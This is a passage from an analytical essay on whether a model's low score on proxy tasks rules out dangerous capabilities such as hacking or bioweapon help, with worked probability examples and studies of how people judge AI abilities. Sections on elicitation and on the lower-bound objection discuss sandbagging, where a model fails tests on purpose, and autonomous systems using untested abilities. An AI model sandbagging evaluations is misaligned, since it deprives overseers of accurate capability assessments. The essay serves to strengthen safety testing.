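Goemans and colleagues start from a looser requirement, that performance on the analogue correlate with the dangerous capability. Later in the same argument, however, they count their hacking challenges as adequate only if a model's failure to reach the threshold *implies* that the danger is of no concern. Correlation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that testers somehow knew what 100 models could do:

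| | Can do the target task | Cannot do the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the analogue | 45 | 5 |
| Fail the analogue | 5 | 45 |

The correlation between passing one task and passing the other is

(45 × 45 − 5 × 5) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.8,

which is higher than the typical correlation between AI benchmarks. Yet 5 of the 50 models that fail the analogue can do the target task.

A task can also support the implication with hardly any correlation. Suppose that the analogue is an easy step that nobody can skip, such as opening an account on a website. Ninety models pass it, but only 10 of those can do the target task. The other 10 models fail it, and none of them can do the target. The correlation is now

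(10 × 10 − 80 × 0) ÷ √(90 × 10 × 10 × 90) = 0.11.

A developer who chose analogues by their correlations would reject this one, even though failing it shows conclusively that a model lacks the capability. But only 10 of the 90 harmless models fail it and are cleared.

### What has to be true for a failure to count

Someone who fails to lift an empty suitcase normally can't lift it when it's full either, but there are exceptions. The person may have been unable to read the instructions, the empty suitcase may have had a broken handle, or they may not have been trying. They may have a trolley for the full suitcase, or an arm in plaster that will be fine next month. A low score on an analogue test can mislead in all of these ways.

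The analogue task should require only abilities that the target task also requires. One of Hu and colleagues' models scored far below chance on medical questions, probably because it didn't write its answers in the format the grading program expected. An attacker reading the answers wouldn't care about their format. Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* warns that most tasks combine several capabilities, and that instruction-following is a particular concern.

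The analogue should also be no harder than the target in other ways. GPT-4 did much worse on Lewis and Mitchell's digit puzzles when they moved the blank cell, a change that gave people no trouble. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a general feature of current systems, in which small changes in phrasing, length or format can turn success into failure in ways that are hard to predict.

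A low score supports the claim that a model lacks a capability only if testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model new *scaffolding*, software that supplies a model with tools and organises its attempts. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

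How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the attackers are unskilled, but that a government might have private collections of software flaws to train a model on.

Even after fine-tuning, a test score can understate a model's ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is better at solving physics problems by simulation than by exact derivation. If testers fine-tune it only on examples of derivation, it will try simulation less often, and its score may not reflect the best it can do. A model might also fail on purpose (*sandbagging*). Fine-tuning on good examples makes this harder, but Balesni and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on what would be enough to prevent it in very capable systems.

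The target task should also be impossible to do without the tested ability. Many of Novick and Holyoak's students solved the marching-band problem by slower methods than the one they had studied, so failing to use that method didn't show that a student couldn't find the answer.

Finally, a low score supports the claim only if the model isn't about to gain the missing skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, but further training made it much stronger. Outsiders can train an open-weight model in the same way, and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps learning while in use. After the developer has tested it, the system might have hundreds of conversations with biology professors and work out steps towards a weapon.

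Testers can rarely be certain that a test meets all five conditions, so a failure is usually evidence rather than proof. That evidence is stronger the less often a capable model would fail the test.

### How much a failure lowers the probability

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model can do the target task. A capable model would fail the analogue 20 per cent of the time, and an incapable one 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be capable, and 20 of those would fail. Of the 900 incapable models, 855 would fail. The chance that a model is capable, given that it failed, is

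20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 2.3%.

Now the tester gives the models that failed a second analogue with the same error rates. Suppose that the two tests are independent, meaning that a capable model that failed the first is no more likely than other capable models to fail the second, and likewise for incapable models. Then 4 of the 20 capable models fail again, as do about 812 of the 855 incapable ones. The chance falls to

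4 ÷ (4 + 812) = 0.5%.

But if the second analogue repeats the first, the same 875 models fail it, and the chance stays at 2.3 per cent. Most pairs of analogues are probably somewhere in between. If half of the 20 capable models also failed the second test, the chance would be about 1.2 per cent.

Two analogues that look different may still be near-repeats of each other. For example, both may use fictional software that puts the model at the same disadvantage, or the tester may use the same weak prompts or poor scaffolding for both.

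The table shows the chance that a model is capable after it fails one analogue, again starting from 10 per cent. That chance depends much more on how often capable models fail than on how often incapable ones do.

| Capable models that fail | Incapable models that fail | Chance that a model that failed is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 8.6% |

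In the last row, failing the test is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability, even though the test rarely gives a false alarm. The first column is the hardest to fill in, because a tester would need models already known to be able to do the dangerous task.

### Can people judge whether an analogue is good enough?

Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting the choice of tasks and thresholds with experiments or expert input, such as estimates of how well attackers of different skill levels would do on the tasks. Whether this works depends on how well people can infer a model's capabilities from what they have seen it do.

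Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person the model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected almost 19,000 responses across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. They were more likely to revise after a wrong answer, with an average chance of 46 per cent, compared with 32 per cent after a right one, as estimated by a program trained on the responses.

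Vafa and colleagues used this program to predict what people would expect of eight models, then compared the predictions with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best when both kinds of mistake counted equally, but came last when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as doubting a right one. The researchers conclude that strong models can make people overconfident. However, the differences in the second comparison were tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, a small one called Alpaca, scored 0.392.

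Overconfidence in a model leads to false alarms, but the mistake more relevant to misses is inferring too much from a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for people, and was no more likely to fail problems people found hard than ones they found easy. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones. When they saw it fail a problem, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people.

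Failing an easy problem is more informative about a human pupil's ability than failing a hard one, but this was not true of ChatGPT 3.5. Someone who sees a model fail a simple analogue may therefore be too sure that it can't do the harder target task.

People also tend to assume that an AI system's abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected this even after seeing evidence against it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified.

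Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so it is reasonable to carry over some belief about a model from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. Slow revision of these beliefs is more worrying in a safety tester, who might hold on to an early impression that a model is weak.

Not all the evidence is discouraging. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that errors on easy tasks affected what people expected of an AI tool, but people relied on it no less than when the errors were on hard tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) claims that human intuitions about how AI generalises are "dramatically off the mark", but it bases this on the abilities that models seem to lack, not on measurements of people's predictions.

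Experts may also be better than ordinary users at judging how well a model will perform. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on the questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, whereas the models' own ratings were a poor guide. So experts can sometimes tell which tasks a model will find hard, but *SciPredict* doesn't address whether they can judge when failure at one task rules out success at another.

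Forecasts of Active Site's trial are closer to the predictions a developer would ask experts to make. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

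The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, though there were so few of them that the gap between the groups could be partly chance. They erred on the side of caution, so a developer who believed them would have restricted the models too soon. Most forecasters also thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to build an influenza virus. Developers need this kind of judgement about an analogue, but nobody has checked whether the forecasters were right.

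In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The experts evidently consider such tests informative, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that the tests predict anything.

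Developers can at least find out whose judgement to trust. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes that people predict test results before anyone runs the tests. If an expert has repeatedly predicted correctly how models would do on new harmless tasks, given their scores on old ones, developers have more reason to trust that expert's judgement about the dangerous task.

### Several tests, wide margins and nearby tasks

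An argument that a model lacks a capability can draw on several analogue tasks and more than one expert. According to a speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI, tries to measure one capability with each test and combines the tests into a suite for one route to harm. If a model fails tests of reasoning, laboratory troubleshooting and the use of biological software, one badly designed test is unlikely to explain all the failures.

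A suite can still have gaps. Balesni and colleagues point out that either it must cover every capability that matters, or there must be good reason to think that a model weak on the existing tests would also be weak on the missing ones. They add that transfer of capability between related tasks, or the lack of it, is "often not straightforward". Goemans and colleagues also note that a company keen to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and they suggest having outsiders check the selection.

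Clymer and colleagues also want a *margin of safety*, which testers would estimate by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task, or parts of it. Suppose they build five imitation networks, from a single unprotected computer to a well-defended company. A model that can't break into even the first is much less likely to prove capable of the dangerous task than one that fails only at the fifth. Better prompts might get a model into one more network, but they are unlikely to get it into five more. The same reasoning explains why few people worry that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, will turn out to be dangerous.

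The margin has to be wider than the improvement outsiders could plausibly achieve. The rise in GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 to 100 per cent suggests that this improvement can be very large. Wide margins are also becoming rare, since leading models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. Clymer and colleagues expected this, rating tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence but giving them a weak rating for how well they would work on more powerful systems.

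The remaining defence is to check the inference on harmless tasks that resemble the target. A tester could treat a second harmless task as the target and count how many of the models that can do it fail the analogue. The proportion that fail would estimate the missing number in the probability calculation, which is the chance that a capable model fails the analogue. Even if every capable model passed the analogue, the tester would need 14 of them to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below 20 per cent, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. The models would also have to be fairly unrelated, and many current models come from a handful of developers.

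Predictions between similar tasks can be accurate. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated hidden scores on three computer-security benchmarks, using the remaining scores and descriptions of the systems. The predicted success rates were typically within about four percentage points of the real ones on a standard measure of calibration. But the panels had seen other results from the same benchmark, and nobody has such results for a real attack.

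Other results suggest that a "nearby" task has to be very similar to the task of interest. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well models predict facts about individual cases in a dataset. Performance varied greatly between questions about the same dataset, so how well a model did on the questions researchers could check often didn't predict how well it would do on one they couldn't.

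### The lower-bound objection

Barnett and Thiergart think that no amount of such testing can establish that a model lacks an ability, and that a failed test isn't, on its own, strong evidence that it does. Success at a task puts a lower bound on a model's ability, but when a model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether better prompts, tools or training would have made it succeed. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might also pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

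Strictly speaking, even the lower bound applies only to the task the model did. Barnett and Thiergart accept this and note that testers have to assume their tasks are a good stand-in for real ones.

Their objection depends on what the developer is trying to show. To prevent misuse, the developer needs to know only that attackers couldn't get the model to do the dangerous task, not the most the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers could in principle establish this by being better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, but they think current tests fall well short of that. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them.

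An AI system acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. If it were also sandbagging, a low score would be very weak evidence that it lacked the capability.

The objection is convincing against treating a low score as proof, but it is too sweeping if it means that failures can never be strong evidence. A model that fails at every level of difficulty, with good tools and after fine-tuning, is much less likely to be capable than one that nobody has tested, just as a failure in the worked example cut the probability from 10 to 2.3 per cent. The weak point in that example is the assumption that 20 per cent of capable models fail. Barnett and Thiergart's security example shows how wrong such a number could be, since GPT-4 Turbo did badly in the first test at something it could do well with better scaffolding. Without a defensible estimate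 of that number, a developer can't say how reassuring a low score is.

### A plan to examine the analogues

Few AI tests come with the evidence needed for such an estimate. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few rigorously measure what models can do.

In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI set up a group to study biology tests for AI. The group includes people from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run such tests, and SecureBio gives technical advice. The group's plan, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, includes checking the *construct validity* of proxy tasks, meaning whether they measure the ability they are supposed to measure.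 The group will also study whether repeated tests give stable scores, how elicitation changes the scores, and how they relate to the results of trials with human participants.

NTI's rule for low scores is close to the conditions above. A low score can help rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers adequately drew out the system's abilities. Otherwise the score may reflect the test rather than the system. NTI notes, for example, that running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change its score, and that testers don't always report which setting they used. It plans to publish a standard template for reporting such details.

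The group won't test any models, and its members may discuss only public information. So it can identify which published analogues lack evidence and outline studies that would supply it, but other organisations will have to run those studies. NTI says the group will publish its findings on methods and its research priorities, and that following its reporting conventions will be voluntary.
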